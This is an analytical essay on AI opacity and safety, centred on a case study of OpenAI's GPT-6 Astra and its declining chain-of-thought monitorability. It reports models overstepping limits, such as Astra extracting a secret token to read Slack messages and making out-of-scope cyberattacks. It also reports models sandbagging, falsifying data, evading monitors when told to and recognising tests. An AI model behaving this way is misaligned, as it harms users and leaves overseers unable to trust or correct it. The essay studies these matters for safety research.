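# AI opacity as a safety concern, and why developers avoid full transparency

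## What opacity means and how AI safety is usually judged

An AI system is opaque when people cannot see how it works. The term is mostly used for general-purpose AI, meaning large models, like the ones behind chatbots, that write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, points out that software in healthcare, finance and education now relies on a small number of these models, so a fault in one can spread to everything that depends on it.

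Opacity can refer to two different problems. Model opacity means that no one, including the developer, can tell by inspecting a model why it produced a given output or action. Company secrecy means that a developer chooses not to publish what it knows about its models, data, tests or incidents.

Model opacity affects even everyday questions, such as which of two used cars to buy. If a chatbot recommends the older one and lists reasons, those reasons are just more output, and no engineer at the company could inspect the model and confirm that they led to the recommendation. Company secrecy is the problem for a novelist who wants to know whether a company trained its chatbot on her books. The company knows what data it used, but it probably won't tell her.

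The two problems make each other worse. Even a company that disclosed everything would leave the car buyer's question open, because it cannot publish an explanation it does not have. But a company can withhold the evidence that other people would need to look for one. This evidence includes training data, which strongly affects what a model produces. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the data kept models from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats. An auditor who cannot see the data cannot check whether such material was removed. Outsiders also cannot easily build and study their own copy, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and the companies have more capable systems in-house than the ones they offer to the public.

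Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold information about their models, including intellectual property, competitive advantage and security. Withholding it can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed data. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) likewise warn that, in algorithmic decisions generally, concerns about trade secrets and about people gaming a system once they know its rules can mask self-serving behaviour by whoever runs it. (A principal-agent problem arises when one party acts on behalf of another while having interests of its own.) It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company's motive is honest or self-serving, because the company often withholds the evidence they would need.

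In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, and philosophers still build on her work. They are deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy (reading code is a specialist skill that most people lack), and the scale and complexity of the algorithms, which make them opaque even to specialists. Disclosure fixes secrecy, and education or a hired expert fixes illiteracy, but these remedies do little about scale and complexity, the source of model opacity.

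### Why a neural network is hard to read

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, and a patient reader can follow it, but nobody writes a language model that way. A language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units, or "neurons", joined by connections of varying strength. Each strength is a number called a weight. During training, the network predicts, for example, the next word of a sentence, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the weights to make similar predictions slightly more accurate. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the network can produce fluent text, and the developer has a file of billions or trillions of numbers.

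The developer can look at every number in that file but has no account of what the numbers mean. A single weight records how strongly one unit affects another, and it has no label tying it to cars, prices or honesty. The network spreads information across many neurons, which makes it hard to isolate the part responsible for a particular behaviour. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to an output.

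Interpretability, the field that tries to do this tracing, has had some successes. In one proof of concept, tools for analysing a language model's internal computation helped evaluators identify harmful behaviours. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began examining its models' internals for signs that they recognised when they were being tested. Still, the techniques need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. On evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that such methods were not in common use and had not been shown to compete with other ways of evaluating a model. They also report significant disagreement among experts about how much the approach will achieve. As a result, computer scientists cannot give a quantified assurance that a system will avoid a specific kind of failure, as engineers in mature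 safety-critical industries often must.

To consider whether better science could fix this, philosophers distinguish systems that are opaque in practice from systems that are opaque in principle. The distinction goes back to Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulation. He defined a process as opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge, and as *essentially* opaque if, given the kind of being the person is, they never could. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) applies the distinction to AI. A system is opaque in practice when a competent person could understand it given unlimited time, but it has too many connections to go through, or the developer retrains it every few weeks, before anyone can finish reviewing it. It is opaque in principle when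 no human, developer or user, is in a position to understand it at all.

Wood and Rebera hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque both in practice and in principle. The claim about practice is hard to dispute, but the claim about principle seems weaker. They argue that a trained model has set part of its own program, without a person necessarily overseeing the process or knowing which parts came from human input and which from statistical patterns in the data. That explains why nobody understands the result now, but it doesn't establish that nobody ever could, and one of the causes they list for opacity in principle is mathematics that people may not know "yet". Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, gives the claim about principle some support by arguing that certain opacity in machine learning does not come from the observer's limits, so a cleverer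 or better-trained observer would not remove it.

The dispute has limited importance for safety, because a developer releasing a model this month has to decide with the methods available now, and an explanation that might become available in ten years doesn't help. Treating opacity as a matter of degree is probably more useful here than treating it as a yes-or-no property. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* defends this approach, and Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Under Beisbart's definition, one can ask whether a new model is harder to understand than the last one, and tests and documents can help answer that.

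### Transparency and openness

A company can let anyone download its model's weights and still give outsiders little information about its practices. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article on a yearly index of company disclosure, distinguishes openness from transparency, which people often treat as the same thing. It calls a model open if anyone can download its weights, and a company transparent if it publishes significant information about its practices. The article reports that open developers tend to be more transparent on average, with IBM and AI21 Labs as good examples, but that three of the most influential open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, are quite opaque.

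Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers run it on their own machines, modify it and probe it for flaws without asking permission. But they get the same file of unlabelled numbers that the developer has. The download usually doesn't include the training data or training code, which is why Bengio and colleagues prefer "open-weight" to "open source" for most of these models. Publishing weights therefore only partly reduces company secrecy, and it leaves the model about as opaque as before.

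Releasing a model's weights also carries risks, because nobody can recall them and malicious users can remove the safeguards. A developer can therefore have a reasonable safety argument for keeping its weights private, but that argument is much weaker for withholding its test results.

### Judging a model by what it does

Nobody can confirm that a model is safe by examining its internal workings, so developers and governments judge it mostly by testing its outputs, testing for dangerous capabilities, and recording what goes wrong after release.

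Tests of outputs include benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that produce a score, and red-teaming, in which people or automated systems try to provoke bad behaviour. Both catch many problems but miss others, and Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in use. In one study, researchers tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions, so the scores alone would not have revealed the problem. Other researchers got past a model's safety training by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense. The risk may therefore still be high when a red team finds no problem, particularly if the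 team had little access or time.

Dangerous-capability tests measure something narrower, which is whether a model has the knowledge or skill to help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Companies and governments rely partly on the results when they make decisions about a release. An advantage of these tests is that they can lead to precautions before any harm occurs. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, although nobody had shown that they would. The weakness of the tests is that the results depend on the model showing what it can do. Experiments have produced models that underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they did. This would be less worrying if people could reliably read a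 model's reasoning, because evaluators could then check whether a poor score reflected a real inability.

Incident records document cases in which developing or deploying AI has directly or indirectly caused harm. They describe real harm, but only after it has occurred, and they depend on somebody noticing it, tracing it to an AI system and reporting it. Bengio and colleagues name the lack of incident reporting as one reason it is difficult to say how well current safety practices work.

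All these methods look for visible harm, meaning damage or dangerous behaviour that shows in outputs, test results or recorded incidents. Most of what the public learns from them comes from two kinds of document, both written by the developer. A system card, or model card, accompanies a model and reports its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards, often with some basic facts about its training. A safety framework is a policy covering many models. It states which risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold, typically in an if-then form: if a model can meaningfully help a novice build a chemical or biological weapon, the company will tighten security and monitoring. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Most of this is still voluntary, though the European Union and California now require some disclosure by law. Outsiders have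 had little chance to check whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because there are no standardised external audits and partly because the companies publish too little information.

Evidence about a model's safety can also come from its chain of thought, the intermediate text that many recent models generate while they work towards an answer. This text is in ordinary language, so a person or a second program can monitor it for signs of a harmful plan, which nobody can do with a list of weights. But the model generates this text too, and it may not match the computation that produces the answer, so monitoring it can be unreliable. Bengio and colleagues warn that if developers train a model to produce harmless-looking chains of thought, the model can learn to mislead instead. A company can also choose whether to show the chain of thought to users, so it is subject to both kinds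 of opacity.

### Two questions

Wood and Rebera, who write mainly about the military, make a serious case that opacity need not matter for safety before anyone has seen harm. They argue that people can use opaque systems responsibly if they have good practical judgment and a minimum of knowledge about how the systems function. In one of their examples, a system wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a human who reviews the video catches the mistake. If the same system were part of an autonomous weapon, there might be no one to catch the mistake, and because users cannot tell which mistakes are possible, they cannot set limits to guard against them. Company secrecy can also make Wood and Rebera's condition hard to meet, because often only the developer has the knowledge that users need.

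Policymakers face a version of the same problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Acting before there is enough evidence may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed to an existing danger. Opacity makes the dilemma worse because a clean record is equally consistent with a safe model and with tests that missed something.

The other question is whether developers will reduce opacity voluntarily. They could publish more of what they know and put more work into models that people can understand. Both cost money and may help competitors, while much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people outside the company. But a company might also gain trust by being candid, or suffer for being visibly secretive. The events of 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on both questions, starting with a model that failed less often in tests while its reasoning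 became harder to read.

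## GPT-6 Astra: fewer visible failures, less readable reasoning

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary written for the launch, reports that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and kept more reliably to what people had authorised it to do, but was harder to monitor. The much longer *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". Monitorability is how far a model's misbehaviour can be detected from what it writes and does, especially from its chain of thought.

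Recorded failures dropped with Astra. There is evidence that the model fails less often, but also that the monitors have become worse at finding failures, which makes the drop much less reassuring.

### What the tests found

The best-known comparison comes from a simulation of Astra working inside OpenAI. The company took 54,218 past tasks from Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra and Sol each write a new final turn, leaving the rest of the conversation unchanged. Another language model simulated the tools. A monitor then graded each turn for misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

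Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, and Sol received 73. If both models were equally likely to draw a flag and the tasks were independent, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. Milder flags, such as those for overstating confidence or claiming success too readily, also became less common, but flags for credential searches increased. In one level 3 case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

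OpenAI ran several other tests that gave the model an obstacle or a temptation, and most favoured Astra by a wider margin. The main exception came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It gave Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity problems and checked whether the model would attack software projects outside the task. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for Sol.

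| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 or higher flags in simulated internal coding | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Level 1 or 2 flags in the same tasks | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get around a refusal from a supervising model | 5% | 0% |
| Attacked a planted, off-limits target during very hard cyber tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
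| Caused a misaligned outcome in workplace software, with no approval policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Completed an out-of-scope attack in AISI's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Clear instructions made a large difference to the AISI result. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 samples when the task didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the task more explicitly ruled it out. "Fewer failures" is therefore a fair summary of OpenAI's own tests, but not of every test.

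To measure monitorability, OpenAI had a second model, the monitor, answer a question about a record of Astra's work, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. The testers knew the correct response, so they could score the monitor. They repeated the test with three views of the record: the reasoning text alone, the actions and outputs alone, and everything together. Astra was harder to monitor than Sol from its reasoning and from the full record, for most lengths of text, but easier to monitor from its actions and outputs.

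Most of the decline occurs because Astra's chains of thought are shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. When Astra did write at length, the gap with Sol mostly closed, although it persisted in two sets of tests.

Astra can write out less of its reasoning because it can solve harder problems without writing any. AISI estimated how hard a competition mathematics problem each model could solve with no written reasoning, measuring difficulty by the time a person would need. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI cautions that Astra's estimate may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data.

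Astra also has more control over its reasoning text. Testers gave models ordinary problems and told them how to reason, such as by using only lowercase letters. For reasoning of about a thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to keep incriminating material out of it. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found models' reasoning generally interpretable and easy to monitor, but named this kind of control as one way that could change.

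When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded, even against monitors that OpenAI uses internally. The company also examined sandbagging and concluded that if Astra tried it covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The testers had told the model to underperform, so the result shows that Astra can sandbag, but is little evidence of whether it would do so unprompted. The admission is still concerning because release decisions depend heavily on capability tests.

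### The dispute over recurrent depth

Two days before the release, The Information reported that OpenAI had built Astra with a technique called recurrent depth, or looped transformers. A transformer, the design behind most language models, passes each token through a stack of layers, probably about 100 in the largest models. That limits how much work the model can do in one pass. Reasoning models get past this limit by writing down an intermediate result in their chain of thought, reading it back and making another pass. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that developers adopted chain of thought to make models more capable, and that its safety benefit was a coincidence.

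With recurrent depth, the model sends an intermediate result back through some of its layers before it writes anything. That result is a list of thousands of numbers that nobody knows how to read. The model therefore does more computation per token, and less of it has to appear as text. Developers have a commercial reason to want this. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the method can considerably reduce the computing power needed for each prompt, at a time when many businesses complain about the cost of the best models.

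How much this matters depends on how many loops the model makes. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on the day of the report that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said the depth of Astra's hidden computation was not substantially greater than that of GPT-4, a 2023 model, according to the LessWrong post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* If he is right, the architecture alone doesn't let Astra do far more hidden reasoning than models people already used.

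Some concern about the technique would remain even then. A commenter on *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* points out that adding layers to an ordinary model makes training slower and more expensive, and nobody can add more once the model is in use. A developer can train a looped model with few loops and raise the number later, with little or no further training. The limit on hidden reasoning then depends more on the developer's restraint and less on the cost of training. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, has proposed a measure of how much hidden sequential reasoning a model can do, which a developer could calculate before training begins. Publishing such a figure for Astra would let outsiders assess Pachocki's claim.

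OpenAI's Pachocki did not deny the reported use of recurrent depth, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks’*. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues described limits on the looping that kept the reasoning legible. But *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), whose review runs to October, found that OpenAI had not categorically confirmed this use of recurrent depth.

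The company did dispute that the technique had made Astra less transparent. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports the company's explanation that Astra writes out its reasoning less often, but that nobody had intended this. Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline to the models becoming more intelligent, not to architecture changes. The system card makes a more limited claim, expressing confidence that architecture did not cause the increase in Astra's control over its reasoning text.

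Two months later, on 10 November, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), co-written by Pachocki. It found that better pretraining and "some architectural changes" improve a model's reasoning without text, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase its control over the text. The summary doesn't attribute Astra's decline to looping, and it is compatible with the system card's claim, which was only about control. But reasoning without text is a large part of why Astra is harder to monitor, and according to the system card, this ability and control over the text rose together. Korbak's broader statement now looks too strong, or at least in need of qualification.

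Most of the critics worked on AI safety, and some had worked at OpenAI. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, wrote that the reported technique "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He had just led an investigation that relied heavily on the written reasoning of OpenAI agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the technique "potentially reckless".

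Several experts who spoke to Kahn worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Davies and Bearman found no confirmed case of a leading model that reasons mainly in this hidden form. But the problem extends beyond one company's architecture. They report that Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, though still legible, and that Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

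People on both sides of the dispute had signed the same warning a year earlier. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that monitoring a model's reasoning is imperfect but promising, that the opportunity may be fragile, and that developers should consider how their decisions affect it. Greenblatt and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind co-wrote this position paper. So did Pachocki, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. The paper also asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, a request that the EU's code of practice turns into a filing duty, and OpenAI did report it. It is much harder to check whether OpenAI weighed monitorability in its decisions, as the paper also asked, because only the company knows how it weighed efficiency against readable reasoning.

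### How much a lower flag rate proves

A monitor's flags count only the misbehaviour it catches. If every flag is correct, the relation is:

true rate = flagged rate ÷ share caught

Suppose the monitors caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour, a figure invented here because OpenAI has not published the real one for these tasks. Sol's flag rate was 0.135%, so its true rate would be 0.169%, or about 91 tasks, and the monitors would have missed 18 of them. If Astra misbehaved just as often, its 34 flags would mean that the monitors caught only 37% of the cases and missed the other 57. Astra would then be no safer than Sol, even though it was flagged about half as often.

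The choice of 80% doesn't matter much. Astra received 47% as many serious flags as Sol, so explaining the whole improvement would take a large drop in the share caught, to 47% of its earlier level, whatever that level was. A smaller drop would explain the whole difference in milder flags, because Astra received 70% as many as Sol. For example, the share caught could fall from 80% to 56%.

Whether falls of this size are plausible depends on what evidence the monitor used. If it used reasoning text, it could have missed a lot because Astra's chains of thought were shorter and emptier. If it used actions, the argument that it missed a lot is much weaker, since Astra was easier to monitor from its actions than Sol was.

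The system card gives mixed evidence on how much the flags depend on the model's chain of thought. According to a caption on the flag results, OpenAI determined misalignment "by judging the model's chain of thought". Elsewhere, the card describes a production monitor for Astra that covers reasoning, actions and outputs together. The definition of level 3 and the published examples, such as taking the Slack token, are mostly about actions. OpenAI found that for many kinds of severe misbehaviour, the actions alone would be incriminating enough to flag.

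I̶t seems unlikely, then, that worse monitoring explains the whole difference between 34 and 73.

The monitors would have had to become less than half as good at detecting problems such as deleted data and stolen credentials. The tests of warnings, planted targets and workplace software also measured the models' actions, and most showed larger improvements than the flags did. The argument is stronger for misbehaviour that leaves no obvious trace, such as a half-hearted attempt at a safety task, because an observer who sees only the actions can't easily tell a bad motive from an honest mistake.

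Astra was easier to monitor from its actions, but in one set of tests OpenAI traced the better score to Astra being worse than Sol at hiding a forbidden action. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was less inclined to hide it. This kind of improvement could disappear in a more skilful model.

Test awareness may weaken the evidence more than missed flags do. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of test awareness 9.6% of the time, against 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI tried to correct for this by excluding every task in which either model showed such signs, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is somewhat reassuring, but the correction relies on reading the chain of thought, so it would miss any test awareness that Astra didn't write down.

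Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had the same difficulty when it tested a near-final version for three days. In one test, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol. But in 41.1% of samples at one of the higher reasoning settings, Astra's reasoning also mentioned being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

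### Whether opacity matters when the results look good

Nobody has shown that Astra's less readable reasoning caused any harm. One could still argue that opacity is a safety concern in itself, mainly because, as the arithmetic above shows, a clean record is weaker evidence of safety when the share of misbehaviour caught is smaller or more uncertain. The model may be no more dangerous than before, but the developer has less basis for saying so. Failing to detect sandbagging could have severe consequences, because the company might release a model with safeguards designed for a weaker one.

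The opposing view is that only outcomes matter. The ethicist Alex John London made an argument of this kind about medical AI in 2019, pointing out that doctors have long relied on treatments whose mechanism nobody understood. Aspirin was on sale for about seventy years before researchers explained how it relieves pain, and patients would have been worse off if doctors had waited. By the same reasoning, someone choosing a model to handle their email and purchases should probably prefer Astra to Sol, since it caused far fewer unauthorised transactions in testing. I̶t is hard to see why

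 that person should accept more errors in exchange for a more readable chain of thought.

The comparison with medicine has limits, though. Unlike aspirin, Astra may be able to tell when it is being tested, since its reasoning often mentions the possibility. Clinical trials also measure outcomes that patients and doctors can observe, such as pain or survival, whereas successful sandbagging looks the same as a lack of ability. Evidence about aspirin accumulated over those seventy years because the drug stayed the same, but evidence about Astra will only partly apply to its successor. London's argument works well for harms that appear quickly and can be counted. For rare or hidden harms, developers need another source of evidence, and readable reasoning has been one of the few available.

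*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez et al., 2025) raises a different objection, that readable reasoning was never as informative as it looked. If the text and the computation differ, a sensible chain of thought may reassure readers for no good reason. In one set of health questions, for example, Astra's answers shifted when testers added a patient's opinion to the prompt. Its chain of thought gave a justification that looked independent of that opinion, so a reader would have misunderstood why Astra answered as it did.

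This is a good argument against treating a clean chain of thought as proof of safety, but the text is still useful. If a model writes that it is going to bypass an access control and then does so, a monitor can learn of the plan from the text, even if the text leaves out most of the computation. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, which suggests that the text is meaningfully related to behaviour. Incriminating text is strong evidence of a problem. As models write less, monitors lose some of that evidence and have to rely more on innocent text, which is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

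Opacity is therefore a reasonable safety concern before any harm appears, mainly because it weakens the safety evidence. The concern is more serious where there is little other evidence. There is plenty about unauthorised purchases and deleted files, but by OpenAI's own account there is very little about deliberate underperformance.

OpenAI defended releasing Astra by arguing that the model's alignment is the main protection against misbehaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer. The company also extended its monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools, which used significant computing power. OpenAI's argument is defensible as long as the evidence of better alignment doesn't depend too heavily on the monitoring that got worse. Much of that evidence doesn't, but the reassurance about test awareness does, and the result for milder misbehaviour may too.

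### What scrutiny achieved

OpenAI probably planned to disclose the decline in monitorability before the leak about recurrent depth. The system card came out only two days after the leak, and it describes a long series of experiments, including work by AISI, that must have taken longer than that. The detailed results were unflattering, and no outsider could have produced them without access to the model's reasoning.

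Criticism may have had more influence on what came next. On 6 September, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He gave three causes: models now mix their reasoning with conversations and tool use that the company has to supervise, they are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they are much smarter without writing out their reasoning. On 9 September, the company revised the system card to stress that an absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. It didn't say whether the critics had prompted the change. According to the title of a press release that Davies and Bearman cite, Senator Chris Van Hollen pressed OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman about the claims surrounding the model and called for a risk assessment of AI capabilities.

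The most significant commitment was Pachocki's promise at the launch event that OpenAI would stop scaling if it lost monitoring ability beyond a certain level. TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra* quotes him as saying, "We will withhold scaling until we can regain enough confidence." His essay repeats the pledge in more general terms, and the system card also mentions "a limit", but none of them gives a number or names a test. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close Astra is to the limit or whether a later model has crossed it.

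Later research suggests that some of the decline is avoidable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. The training improved monitorability in all three test models, whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways. Whether it would work on a model like Astra is an open question. Cost is another obstacle. OpenAI had earlier found that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one with a short chain, according to Inc. Russia's summary of the company's November study. The smaller model is easier to monitor but takes more computing power to run, which becomes expensive for a company that handles millions of requests.

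The November study predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Davies and Bearman take the Astra case as evidence that disclosing a decline can damage a developer's reputation, but also that reputational pressure alone may not be enough to prevent a decline. One reason is that OpenAI disclosed the decline on the day it released Astra, so it had already decided to release the model before anyone could criticise the finding.

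## What safety frameworks and laws require developers to examine

OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and decided for itself how much that mattered. Safety frameworks and a few recent laws exist partly to make developers settle such questions in advance. But most of their rules take effect only after a test or an incident has revealed a danger, so a model that nobody can read might satisfy them without anyone having to ask whether its opacity is a problem.

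### The criticism that safety work looks for visible failures

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that people working on AI safety focus too much on obvious failures, such as a shocking answer or a dramatic misuse. They think many of the most serious failures in systems already in use are plausible-looking errors that arise from interactions between components, build up over time, and weaken the people and institutions that would otherwise have caught them. Few organisations adopt a system that is obviously broken, so a system that people routinely trust and that is too opaque to challenge may be more dangerous.

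Suppose an insurer requires a clerk to approve every decision its AI system proposes. The clerk has two minutes for each claim, can't see the underlying evidence, and approves 98% of the proposals unchanged. The system may be very good, or the clerk may have stopped checking, and the insurer's incident log would look the same either way. Kasneci and Kasneci call the second possibility "fictional human oversight". They suggest, among other measurements, planting errors in the cases and counting how many the reviewer catches.

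They sort the quiet failures into five layers:

| Layer | What has to hold | Example of a quiet failure |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Users can see what supports an answer and how uncertain it is | A chatbot cites a real document that doesn't support its claim |
| Control | Permissions hold, even under attack | An instruction hidden in an email takes over an assistant |
| Temporal | The system stays safe over long use and after updates | False information stored in one session steers a later one |
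| Organisational | People can audit the system, overrule it and assign responsibility | A reviewer signs off without time to check |
| Ecosystem | The information that people and models rely on stays diverse and checkable | New models learn from the output of old ones, and rare cases disappear |

Across all five layers, the question is whether errors remain "visible, contestable, containable, and recoverable", meaning that someone can notice an error, challenge it, limit the damage and put it right.

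Kasneci and Kasneci describe their article as a perspective piece, and it contains no new data and no estimate of how common these failures are. Some parts rest on other researchers' experiments, which found, for instance, that users often accept incorrect AI recommendations and that adding explanations doesn't reliably help. Nobody has shown that quiet failures do more damage overall than visible ones. That claim is hard to prove or refute because people undercount failures they don't notice.

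The criticism also does not apply directly to developers' safety frameworks, because Kasneci and Kasneci write mostly about organisations that use AI, and the frameworks do deal with harm that nobody has seen yet. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) accepts that a new kind of risk may call for significant safeguards even if the harm has never occurred. But it still depends on someone seeing a dangerous capability. If nobody can tell whether a model is showing its capabilities, the frameworks might have the blind spot that Kasneci and Kasneci describe.

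### A model that passes every test

Heron, a hypothetical model, does office work and programming. It scores below every threshold for dangerous capabilities, and nobody has recorded any harm from it. But it reasons in lists of numbers that neither a person nor a monitoring program can interpret, so its developer can't tell whether Heron lacks the dangerous capabilities or is deliberately underperforming on the tests.

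Suppose first that OpenAI had built Heron. The company's Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. Critical thresholds cover qualitatively new dangers, such as a model that helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. The harms OpenAI has in mind involve thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

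Before release, Heron would go through automated tests, and the results would go to a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group. If the scores stay below the levels OpenAI has set beforehand, the group may conclude that the model has neither High nor Critical capability and "recommend no further action", after which Heron could go on sale.

The framework might delay it in two ways. The advisory group can ask for a deeper investigation if it wants more evidence, and a cautious group might well ask. OpenAI also lists sandbagging as a research category, an area it studies but has not yet made a full tracked category. The planned response is to find a testing method that overcomes the sandbagging, or else to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability. This is a sensible response to Heron, but someone would first have to suspect that Heron was sandbagging, and its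 unreadable reasoning removes one of the main ways to find out.

Two other relevant OpenAI requirements do not apply to Heron because it is below the High threshold. OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model capable of long autonomous work has High or Critical capabilities. It also requires a stronger argument for a model's safeguards if the model is above the High threshold and shows that it can undermine them.

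Opacity is not a tracked category, which makes sense because it isn't a capability that could cause severe harm by itself. It would fit better among the research categories, which include abilities that could weaken safeguards against other risks. Reasoning well without readable text seems to be such an ability.

The framework can have real consequences when an incident or a test result makes the danger visible. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the Hugging Face break-in and preliminary evidence that Astra might have Critical cyber capability as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and stopped a significant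 number of research workloads until they met a tougher security standard.

OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to covering Heron. OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, and it sets a much lower bar for severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also defines three tiers for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. A tier 2 model works at roughly the level of a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by chain-of-thought monitoring. A tier 3 model outperforms the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably show whether it is escaping human control.

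It is unclear which tier Heron would fall into. Tier 3 seems to fit because monitoring Heron's reasoning can't rule anything out, but that tier also requires exceptional ability. Heron doesn't exactly evade a monitor either, since there is nothing for the monitor to read. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, apart from the risks of self-improvement, and expects they may change substantially.

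The framework's approach to uncertainty may therefore matter more than the tiers. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold, without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule that out. If OpenAI applied this approach to Heron, it could require safeguards or refuse to deploy the model. This would be a good answer to the problem, but it depends on the company's judgment because the framework doesn't specify how unreadable a model has to be before its low scores stop being reassuring.

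### What the law adds

The main laws leave most of that judgment to the company, but they require it to describe its approach and report certain things to a public authority.

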